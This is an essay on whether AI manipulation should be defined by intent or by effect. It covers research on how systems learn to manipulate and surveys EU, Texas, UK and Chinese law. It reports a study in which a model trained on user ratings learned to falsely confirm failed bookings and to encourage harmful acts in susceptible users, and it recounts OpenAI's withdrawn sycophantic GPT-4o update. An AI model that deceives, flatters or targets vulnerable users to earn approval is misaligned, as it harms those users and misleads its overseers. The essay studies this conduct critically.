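A charity that uses a language model to write its fundraising letters may send one that makes pensioners feel very guilty, although nobody at the charity wanted that. If manipulation is defined by intent, whether the letter is manipulative then depends on whether it makes sense to attribute such an aim to the model.

### How a system can learn to manipulate

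*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, describes how a system can manipulate people without its designers wanting it to. Language models learn by imitating human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation, and developers can't easily filter it out because it can be subtle. Systems also learn from feedback such as approval, clicks or watch time, and manipulation can increase all of these. A video recommender might draw users into a long series because people hate to abandon something they have already spent hours watching. The charity's model could have copied guilt-inducing phrases from old appeals or learned them because they brought in donations.

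The paper describes such behaviour along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. In this sense, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.

An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance, while a system with a strong incentive may never act on it because it had too little data or training. Adding intent to the definition is meant to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives. A definition without intent might count any covert, harmful influence that the system has an incentive to exert. Under that definition, an algorithm still trying out notifications at random would manipulate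 people the first time it sent one that made them anxious, even if it never did so again.

The paper treats covertness as a likely prerequisite for manipulation, because influence that people know about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. This classification has no category for open nagging, which is rarely coercive. Covertness is also hard to measure. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes, and even a trained system's designers may not understand what it is doing.

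### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams to work out which incentives a training set-up can create. A diagram has one node for the system's decision, one or more for the utility that training maximises, and others for relevant features of the environment. Arrows show what affects what. An incentive to control some variable X is possible if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision to utility by way of X:

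decision → X → utility

For a recommender rewarded for clicks, one causal path runs from the posts it shows, through the user's later opinions, to clicks. The recommender may therefore have an incentive to change those opinions, perhaps because emotional users are easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the recommender has no incentive to control them because its posts can't change them. If the posts also kept people awake, and tiredness had no effect on clicks, the lost sleep would be a side effect that the recommender had no incentive to cause.

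A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If angry users clicked exactly as often as calm ones, the recommender would not get more clicks by making them angry. The diagram doesn't include click rates, so it can't show whether the incentive exists or how strong it is. Drawing the diagram also requires knowing the causes involved, and a diagram of the reward alone will not show manipulation that a model has learned by imitation.

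Designers can sometimes remove a system's incentive to change users' opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The system then gets no extra reward for changing the user's opinions, provided the predictions don't already include the effects of earlier posts. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt use the same idea in their method for protecting delicate states, such as political beliefs.

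### Formal definitions of intent

A system can have an incentive without acting on it, so researchers have also tried to define intent precisely enough to apply to software. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that people act in order to affect something if they would have no reason to act once it was settled anyway. They first define an intended action as one that the agent performed, that had at least one alternative, and that the agent expected to turn out at least as well as any alternative. They then define what it is to intend to affect something. An agent intends to affect certain variables by an action if some set that includes those variables meets two conditions:

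- (a) If every variable in the set were guaranteed to have the value that the action would give it, some alternative would be at least as good for the agent.
- (b) No smaller part of the set meets condition (a).

Condition (b) excludes by-products. Finally, an agent intends to bring about a particular outcome if the agent intends to affect the relevant variable, thinks the outcome possible, and expects no other possible value of the variable to be better. For example, suppose a surgeon performs a dangerous operation on a patient with lung cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but he intended the patient to survive.

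Whether an outcome counts as intended depends on the alternatives considered. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both outcomes if the alternative is not working, but only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is a job that pays the same and would please his parents.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a flaw in the last part of the definition. Suppose a recommender earns its reward when someone watches a video, and the best outcome for it is that users fall asleep with the app running. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the recommender intends users to fall asleep, even though it can't make them do so. Ward and colleagues avoid the problem by counting an outcome as intended only in circumstances where the system's choice affects it.

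Their recommender can keep people watching either by matching viewers' tastes or by showing addictive videos, and both policies earn the maximum reward. The same reasoning implies that it intends people to watch under both policies, so that intention can't be what makes the addictive policy manipulative.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, borrows from criminal law. A system directly intends a result of its action if:

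1. it could have chosen a different action;
2. it can observe or infer the result;
3. by its own estimate, the action can foreseeably cause the result; and
4. either it aims at or desires the result, or some alternative was, by its own estimate, less likely to cause it.

The result doesn't have to be likely, and the attempt doesn't have to succeed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* paraphrases the fourth condition as requiring that the result benefit the system, but Ashton's wording doesn't require this. The second half of that condition follows the practice of courts, which infer a defendant's aims from their choices because they can't observe those aims directly.

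Taken literally, this makes direct intent very broad. A man who has a rotten tooth pulled foresees the pain and could have avoided it by staying at home, so he seems to intend it directly. But Ashton uses this example to illustrate oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain, whether or not the agent wants them. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) defines oblique intent without requiring an observer to know the system's utility function. This would help an investigator who could show that a system predicted its users' distress but couldn't show what it was ultimately trying to achieve.

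### The anxious notification

A hypothetical app can send either an anxious notification, which hints that the user is missing something important, or a plain one, which gives the number of new messages. The anxious one brings users back 30% of the time and the plain one 20%. The AI system that chooses between them is rewarded only for how many users return, so it learns to send the anxious one.

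Researchers then prevent the anxious notification from making a test group anxious, perhaps by assuring them that nothing in the app is ever urgent. The anxious notification now brings back only 18%, while the plain one still brings back 20%, and the system switches to the plain one. Anxiety therefore accounted for 12 of the original 30 percentage points. The system had been sending anxious notifications because they made people anxious, in the sense that it would have sent plain ones if they hadn't.

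Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test guarantees the anxiety instead of blocking it. Applying it requires knowing how well the plain notification would do if users were going to be just as anxious anyway. The figures so far don't include this, and the last two rows of the table show two possibilities.

| Situation | Anxious notification | Plain notification | Better for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
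| Normal | 30% | 20% | Anxious |
| Route through anxiety blocked | 18% | 20% | Plain |
| Users anxious anyway, and anxiety helps both notifications | 30% | 32% | Plain |
| Users anxious anyway, but anxiety helps mainly the anxious notification | 30% | 22% | Anxious |

If anxiety adds 12 points to either notification, the system has no reason to choose the anxious one once users are already anxious, so by the definition it intends to affect their anxiety. If anxious users return mainly when a notification plays on their fear, the anxious one is still better even for users who are already anxious. The definition then implies that the system intends to bring users back but not to make them anxious. That seems wrong, since the system depends on anxiety just as much in both cases. Blocking the route through anxiety is a better test of whether anxiety is a means to the reward.

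But the switch doesn't show that the system represents anxiety. Software that records only who received which notification and who came back would switch too, because its records would show 18% against 20%. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition depends on the agent's own beliefs, and Ashton's requires the system to foresee the result. By either definition, a system that doesn't represent anxiety can't intend to cause it.

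When the system switches is therefore important evidence. If it switches only after collecting new data, trial and error is enough to explain the change. If it switches as soon as it learns that these users won't become anxious, it is probably using some model of how its notifications work. The researchers would also have to check that they had blocked only the anxiety, because people who have heard that nothing is urgent may stop believing the alarming notification.

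Even a system that intended to make people anxious might not meet a philosopher's definition of manipulation. Noggle's 1996 definition would also require it to have a view about how anxious they ought to be. Baron's would require it to disregard a risk of influencing them in the wrong way, and such disregard is hard to attribute to software that only compares two percentages.

### Why a language model's goals are harder to read off

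The notification system has two options and one known reward. A language model can write almost anything, its training combines many kinds of feedback, and users can give it new goals during a conversation.

Ward and colleagues propose a test of intent that needs no access to a system's beliefs or utility function. If the system changes its behaviour when an outcome is guaranteed to happen anyway, that is evidence it intended the outcome. They instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and it stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted but continued when the user mentioned an apple. This is good evidence that GPT-4 gave the hints to get the user to say "banana".

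Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once the user's knowledge was guaranteed. But perhaps GPT-4 hadn't recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or perhaps it had, and the extra sentence led it to prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful. The researchers wanted to change only one fact about the user, but they had to add words to do so, and those words may also have changed how GPT-4 interpreted the situation or what its goals were.

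*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) identifies the same problem more generally. Treating a model as if it had beliefs and desires often helps to predict its behaviour. But what a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model that manipulates a character in a test may be pursuing a goal of its own or playing the role it infers the researchers intended.

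A single suspicious output is weak evidence of intent. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. If the coins are fair, the system will say in a quarter of its outputs that it will trade and won't admit it. Those outputs look like a plan to deceive, although the coin flips produced them without any planning.

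Repeated trials can rule out chance as the explanation for a pattern in a model's answers. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) infers a "deceptive intention" when a model's answers to two types of task differ systematically, but acknowledges that this measure alone can't confirm deception. Even inferring intention is questionable, because a systematic difference can have other causes. For example, a model might favour one kind of answer because that kind was more common in its training text.

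### Models that learned to single out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users talked to the model as a therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft, and it learned to encourage the users who would rate encouragement highly.

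The researchers then changed the simulation so that only 2% of therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. In the main version, the background information implied that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model learned to target them even without such hints. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

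Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

As in the notification example, blocking one way of earning the reward led the model to learn another. This shows how strongly the reward shaped the model's behaviour. But the new behaviour emerged during training, so it isn't evidence that a finished model was looking for a way round an obstacle.

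Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and often showed a willingness to deceive users for their own good. It rarely stated a harmful motive. Taken at face value, this reasoning resembles that of Tonya's friend, who manipulates her because he wants her to be safe. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers, and the researchers suspect that training had taught this one to rationalise whatever earned a high rating. The reasoning is therefore poor evidence of whether the model meant to manipulate anyone or meant well.

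The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to be exploitable. The results show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, including in larger models from another family, but they do not show how common it is in real products.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A few months later, something similar but less extreme happened in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

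OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is the company's own diagnosis, not the result of a controlled experiment, but it fits what Williams and colleagues found.

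Nobody seems to have wanted the model to behave this way, and OpenAI's published guidelines explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI deliberately released the update, even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off and staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. None of the company's release checks tested for sycophancy. It went ahead because other evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Their approval was a poor safeguard, since a model that had learned to please people would naturally win it.

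Under Baron's definition, OpenAI would have been reckless if it had disregarded a known risk that the model would influence people in the wrong way. It knew of the risk in general, but its testers' warning was vague and it had some evidence that the update was an improvement, so its conduct looks more like carelessness than clear recklessness. OpenAI has since said that the release was the wrong decision and that it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

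### Whether the manipulator is the machine or its makers

When a programmer chose an algorithm's behaviour, one can say that the algorithm manipulates no one and that people who call it manipulative really mean the company behind it. Ashton describes a dispute in Singapore over automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the going rate. The programmer had set the price months earlier, and the trading programs always gave the same output for the same input, so the court considered what the programmer had known and intended when writing them. If a system learns its own behaviour, there may be no such intention.

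Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson discuss machines of this second sort in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*. They consider adjusting existing theories slightly to cover these machines. They also consider the view that it hardly matters whether machines literally manipulate us, as long as describing them this way helps us make sense of our dealings with them. They tentatively prefer changing the concept of manipulation so that it suits machines better.

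They explain their proposal in a Cardiff University blog post, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), using the example of an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to show people what interests them. The algorithm learns to show extremist videos calling for insurrection, along with gun advertisements, because both sympathisers and horrified opponents keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this, yet the algorithm seems to have manipulated people.

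Dropping the requirement of intent without replacing it would count too many things as manipulation. Pepp and her co-authors imagine Daniel, three months sober, who becomes desperate for a drink when he sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with. The stranger hasn't manipulated him. They therefore count a behaviour as manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making and this tendency is part of the reason the behaviour exists. The algorithm shows extremist videos partly because they hold people's attention in this way, but the stranger's looks aren't explained by their effect on Daniel.

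Their condition suits the notification example well, because the switch at 18% is the kind of evidence it requires and nobody has to decide whether the system represents anxiety. But it may be too broad. Babies presumably cry partly because crying moves parents to act before they think, and few people would call a newborn manipulative. The condition also depends on what it means to bypass reason, which has long been difficult to say.

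The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another answer, that the fault lies in the designers' lack of care, and Klenk's account of careless influence could apply to designers too. This answer makes it clear whom to blame, but it oddly implies that two companies could run identical algorithms with identical effects and only the less careful company's would be manipulative.

More plausibly, Pepp and her co-authors' condition can determine whether an algorithm's behaviour is manipulative, and the care its makers took can determine whether they are to blame. Pepp and her co-authors hold something like this view, since they call the algorithm the manipulator but expect companies to take precautions before releasing it. Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger likewise insist that attributing intent to a system doesn't excuse its designers. How much care designers owe depends on what they can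 foresee. The engineer at Instagram may have had no warning, but a company that now trains a chatbot on its users' approval can hardly say that nobody knew the chatbot might learn to manipulate them.

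## How laws choose between intent and effect

If a chatbot learns to manipulate people without anyone at the company wanting it to, the legal definition of the offence determines whether the company has broken the law. A 2025 Texas statute applies only where there is intent to cause certain kinds of harm. Under EU consumer law, the test is a practice's likely effect on consumers, whatever the trader intended. The test in the EU's AI Act can be met by either intent or effect, but the Act's further conditions on method and harm exclude a great deal of manipulation.

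### The four conditions of Article 5(1)(a)

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that are illegal throughout the European Union, and point (a) of its first paragraph deals with manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
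2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

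The Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the prohibitions by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts this link as a fifth condition.

Objective and effect are alternatives only within the third condition, so proving a bad intention isn't enough. Suppose a company flashes hidden images at people to make them switch to its brand of chewing gum. It has the objective and uses a forbidden technique, but switching gum does nobody significant harm.

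The European Commission gives a similar example in which the manipulation does people good. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get its users to stop smoking. They suffer some discomfort and stress, but the long-term health benefits outweigh these, so the Act doesn't prohibit the chatbot. A chatbot that played on Tonya's feelings to keep her away from an abusive partner would probably be legal for the same reason.

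To decide whether harm is significant, the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects add up. Serious damage to someone's health or finances is significant, but bruises normally are not. The Commission also wants the effect on each individual to be material, so a system that tricked a million people out of one euro each might be legal under this article, although consumer law could still forbid it.

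### How "or the effect of" came into the text

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, was based on intent. It covered only subliminal techniques that an AI system deploys "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour, and only physical or psychological harm. It would not have covered the anxious notifications, both because users can see them and because nobody chose them in order to distort anyone's behaviour.

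According to the Future of Privacy Forum, amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques, effects on groups, financial harm, and distortion that occurs merely as an effect. A text dated 27 April 2023, which the law firm Taylor Wessing reproduced in *AI Act* (2023), already contains the phrase "the objective to or the effect of", which makes intention unnecessary. The same sentence also contains "purposefully manipulative", which suggests intention.

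A later change narrowed the rule slightly. In the 2023 text, harm had only to be "likely", as it did in Algolia's *Article 5*, an unofficial version based on the provisional agreement between the EU's institutions. The final Act says "reasonably likely", which raises the question of what a reasonable company could have expected.

### What "purposefully" means

"Purposefully manipulative techniques" most naturally means techniques that somebody uses in order to manipulate. If so, the word "effect" in the third condition would add little, because the second condition would already exclude any company that never meant to manipulate anyone.

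The European Commission avoids this result by defining manipulative techniques as those that "are designed or objectively aim to" influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy and free choice. It adds that the prohibition covers manipulation that a system learned from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. The Commission cites *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* for the point about training data.

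The guidelines also cover people who notice an attempt to influence them but can't resist it, so the rule could in principle apply to a chatbot that openly begs users not to log off. A definition that requires the influence to be hidden would miss this case.

For the third condition, the Commission allows the objective to belong to the provider (roughly, the company that develops the system), the deployer (the organisation that uses it) or the system itself. The Act defines an AI system as something that may pursue implicit objectives, so its drafters didn't need to settle whether software has a mind. An investigator who relied on the system's own objective would still need a way to identify it, such as the formal definitions of machine intent that researchers have proposed. Relying on the effect would usually be easier, because the Commission calls intent "a sufficient, but not a necessary,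 condition". Intent is sufficient only for the third condition, and the other three still have to hold.

### How much of an effect there must be

The distortion need not have happened yet. The European Commission takes this rule from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. Under that directive, a practice need only be likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The Commission explains "likely" as "capable", which is a weaker word, since almost any fluent chatbot is capable of talking someone into a bad decision. But the Commission also asks for sufficient indications, based on scientific knowledge and on information about how the system affects people in practice, so a bare possibility shouldn't be enough.

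The average consumer is someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Authorities can apply this standard without showing that a particular percentage of people fell for a practice. In a 2024 case about the Italian company Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions.

Considering only the average person works poorly when a system singles out susceptible users, as Williams and colleagues' therapy model learned to do. The Commission says authorities should normally consider the average member of the group that a system targets, but may examine the effect on specific individuals where manipulation is personalised.

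The third condition also requires a baseline, since people must have made a decision that they would not otherwise have made. The guidelines describe this baseline in at least three ways: what people would have decided if they had never encountered the AI system or its deceptive content, if they had not been subject to the manipulative techniques, or if they had been fully aware of the influences on them.

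A shopping assistant might recommend an expensive phone contract and hide a cheaper one. Its users may be no worse off than if they had never used it, because a shop would have sold them the same contract. But they have lost money compared with users of an assistant that showed both contracts. The second comparison suits Article 5 better, because the article concerns techniques and this comparison isolates the technique's effect.

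### The well-being chatbot and the return of fault

The European Commission's example of unintended manipulation is a chatbot whose provider wants to help people live healthily. The chatbot instead exploits some users' vulnerabilities and encourages dangerous habits, such as exercising excessively without rest or water. It is reasonable to expect that some users will follow this advice and may have a heart attack or another serious health problem. The Commission concludes that the Act prohibits this chatbot even if the provider intended neither the manipulation nor the harm.

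The Commission gives two reasons, however. The chatbot can distort users' behaviour in a significantly harmful way, and the provider has not taken appropriate measures to prevent this. The first reason concerns effects, and the second concerns how the provider behaved.

Elsewhere, the guidelines also take precautions into account. A system whose manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" isn't using purposefully manipulative techniques, as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. In assessing the likelihood of harm, authorities should judge objectively whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen it and whether it did anything about it.

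This is a test of negligence rather than intent. Unlike a reckless manipulator in Marcia Baron's sense, a negligent provider may not have noticed the risk, but is at fault because a reasonable provider would have. That standard suits a case like OpenAI's release of the flattering version of GPT-4o, though the Act would also require significant harm.

Suppose two companies release chatbots that give the same dangerous advice equally often. One tested its chatbot and added filters that missed some cases, while the other did nothing. On the Commission's reading, the first company may have a defence, even though its users are in just as much danger. A regulator could reply that precautions that made no difference were not appropriate. The more regulators reason this way, the closer the rule comes to depending on effects alone.

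The exception also depends on what "incidental" means, which the guidelines don't define. The clearest example is hallucination, when a generative model makes up information. The Commission says this may not count as deception if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if the system isn't meant for sensitive settings such as health or elections, where serious harm is likely. Influencing people is usually not why these mistakes occur. But Williams and colleagues' ticket-booking model lied because lying pleased its users, and it would be odd to call those lies incidental.

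If "incidental" excludes whatever a system has learned because it works on people, precautions can't exempt a system that has learned to manipulate. But the well-being example suggests that the lack of precautions is part of what makes such a system illegal, and the guidelines don't resolve the conflict.

#### Causes outside the system

*Recital 29*, an explanatory paragraph in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, says that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion results from external factors that the provider or deployer couldn't control or reasonably foresee. This is puzzling, because intention shouldn't matter if an effect is enough. The wording is probably left over from the 2021 proposal, which did require intent and had a similar sentence about when one may presume it.

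In its guidelines, the European Commission instead reads the passage as a point about causation. A provider can test a chatbot and limit its harm, but may be unable to foresee that a user will become depressed because of events in their personal life. Harm from those events doesn't count against the chatbot. This reading makes better sense of the final text, though "reasonably foreseeable" is again a standard courts commonly use to judge negligence.

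#### The 2026 amendments

Article 5(1)(a) contains no explicit defence for careful providers. The Commission inferred one, but *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it left point (a) unchanged but added two prohibitions that depend on fault. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider, the company that supplies the system, breaks these rules if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks them through lack of care, if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system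 lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer, who uses the system, breaks them only through intent, by using it for the purpose of producing the material.

A company accused of unintended manipulation could argue that this is the fair way to treat unintended outcomes and that the Commission had already read point (a) similarly. An opponent could answer that legislators expressly applied such a defence to the two new prohibitions and not to point (a). The opponent has the better argument from the wording. The company can add that violations of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which is why the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the article narrowly.

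#### Enforcement so far

The prohibition has applied since February 2025, but the Commission's AI Office and national authorities gained the power to enforce it only on 2 August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels*. National preparations were slow. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, reported in March that the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries for 27 member states.

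The 2026 amendments made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and for systems built into very large online platforms. These probably include most popular chatbots. People can complain to the AI Office about a suspected violation, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that they can't do so anonymously.

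No decision under Article 5(1)(a) appears to have been announced by early December 2026, so the Commission's account of fault remains untested. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, describes an early investigation by the AI Office, but that investigation concerns AI agents that hacked into other firms, not manipulation.

### The Texas statute

Since 1 January 2026, Texas's *Business and Commerce Code* has prohibited developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime. The rule's heading is "Manipulation of human behavior", but it doesn't require manipulation in any of the philosophers' senses. It would cover a system that openly gave someone honest reasons to commit a crime. It also covers encouragement that nobody follows, just as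 Noggle's definition includes failed attempts.

The rule excludes most of what worries people about systems that learn for themselves. If a company released a chatbot that had learned from users' ratings to encourage theft, and nobody at the company had wanted this, it would be hard to show that the company had intentionally aimed to encourage theft.

The wording leaves some doubt about whose intention counts, because grammatically the aim belongs to the manner of development or deployment. The bill as first introduced in the Texas Legislature was clearer, because it said that an AI system must not be "intentionally developed or deployed to" incite people. The more natural reading of the new wording is that the intention must be that of the people who develop or deploy the system, since the sentence restricts what they may do. A lawyer might still argue that it covers an aim the system acquired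 in training.

A separate section of the original bill, on manipulation that circumvents informed decision-making, also barred AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices. The enacted section on manipulation mentions neither deception nor informed decisions. According to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, the bill's sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, said that Texas wanted to address harms from the misuse of AI, whereas Colorado was regulating high-risk uses. A rule about intentions fits that goal, since people who misuse a system usually know what they are trying to do. It also gives developers more certainty, because they don't have to predict how users will respond to a conversation.

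### Consumers and financial markets

A misleading or aggressive practice breaches the EU's consumer directive if it is likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. The directive doesn't require intent or significant harm. Even accurate information can be misleading if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the decision. The directive would therefore cover the shopping assistant that hides the cheaper contract, whoever or whatever decided to hide it. But it applies only to commercial practices, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot that frightened people out of voting.

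Two countries can define manipulation of the same financial activity differently. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the US Supreme Court said that "manipulative" in the main American securities statute connotes intentional or wilful conduct designed to deceive or defraud investors. A separate American law on commodities trading defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution.

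In the United Kingdom, the civil rules on market abuse cover trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The trader doesn't need to have intended this, although someone with legitimate reasons who followed an accepted market practice has a defence. People who spread false information are liable if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false or misleading, so negligence is enough. British criminal law still requires a guilty state of mind.

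A trading algorithm might learn by trial and error that it can move prices by placing large orders and then withdrawing them. An American prosecutor would have to find a person who intended this, perhaps someone who saw what the algorithm was doing and let it continue. A British regulator could start from the misleading orders. The British approach catches more unintended manipulation, but it could also penalise a firm whose clumsy but honest trading misled others.

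### Risks, companions and foreign interference

A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, helps companies show that their general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act. The Tribune's *EU’s AI Act kicks in, deepfake labels must under new rules* reported that providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as a risk of enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It mentions persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as means.

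"Strategic" suggests that somebody has a plan, but the provider doesn't need one. It has to consider what its model would enable. The description is also broader than Article 5 because it includes persuasion and covers distorted beliefs that nobody has yet acted on. This breadth is tolerable in a code under which a company that finds a risk has to assess and reduce it but hasn't committed an offence. The description would be much harder to defend as the definition of something punishable by a fine.

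In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on chatbots that imitate people. They would forbid providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to induce users to make unreasonable decisions. This rule combines method with effect, and someone would have to judge which decisions are unreasonable. The draft would also forbid providers from making psychological control or addiction a design goal, which is a rule about purpose. A company whose chatbot was unintentionally addictive could defend itself more easily against the second rule than against the first.

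The EU's term "foreign information manipulation and interference", which comes from its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, describes a mostly legal pattern of behaviour that threatens, or could harm, values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative in character, intentional and coordinated. By contrast, the statutory definition of political propaganda in *Meese v. Keene* could apply to a film simply because it was of a kind that would influence people. Requiring intention protects people who innocently repeat a foreign government's story. But the EU definition leaves open what counts as manipulative, and the word "foreign" excludes domestic campaigns that use identical methods.

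The table compares these rules. "Not required" means that authorities don't have to show the element.

| Rule | Mental state | Method | Effect on people | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Objective to distort behaviour, unless there is a distorting effect | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Materially distorted behaviour, unless that is the objective | Significant, and actual or reasonably likely |
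| Texas AI statute | Intentional aim | Any incitement or encouragement | Not required | Not required, but the aim must be self-harm, harm to others or crime |
| EU consumer directive | Not required | Misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair commercial practices | Likely change in an average consumer's decision | Not required |
| US securities law | Intent to deceive or defraud | Controlling or artificially affecting prices | Not required for attempts | Not required when the regulator sues |
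| UK civil rules on market abuse | Not required for trades; for false information, knew or ought to have known | Trades, orders or information | False or misleading signals, actual or likely | Not required |
| EU code of practice | Not required of the provider | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | Possible distortion of behaviour or beliefs | Risk on a large scale |
| China's 2025 draft, rule on decisions | Not required | Algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps | Unreasonable decisions | Not required |
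| EU term for foreign interference | Intentional and coordinated | "Manipulative in character" | Not required | Actual or potential harm to values or political processes |

### What each choice makes easy or hard to prove

The company holds most of the evidence of its intent. An investigator needs emails, design documents, or records of which versions the company compared and why it chose one. If these show that managers knew a chatbot was pushing vulnerable users to exhaust themselves and kept that behavior because it sold subscriptions, the case is strong, and the investigator doesn't have to estimate how many users followed the advice. Without such records, a rule about intent is nearly useless against a system that learned its behavior on its own.

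Such a rule can also give companies a reason not to test for manipulation. A developer that finds some and releases the system anyway will have trouble claiming ignorance, while one that never tested can still claim it. A negligence standard removes this advantage, because failing to test may itself be negligent. This is a good reason to keep some version of the Commission's test of precautions, even though it complicates a rule about effects.

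Investigators can gather some evidence of likely effects without the company's help. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 trial conversations with the well-being chatbot and receives dangerous advice in 30 of them. If a million users had similar conversations, about 30,000 would receive such advice. The regulator would also need evidence of how many of them would follow it and how many of those would be seriously harmed. Under the Texas statute, the 30 conversations would be little evidence of anyone's aim. Under Article 5(1)(a), they could support a finding that the chatbot distorts behaviour, though the regulator would still need separate evidence of harm.

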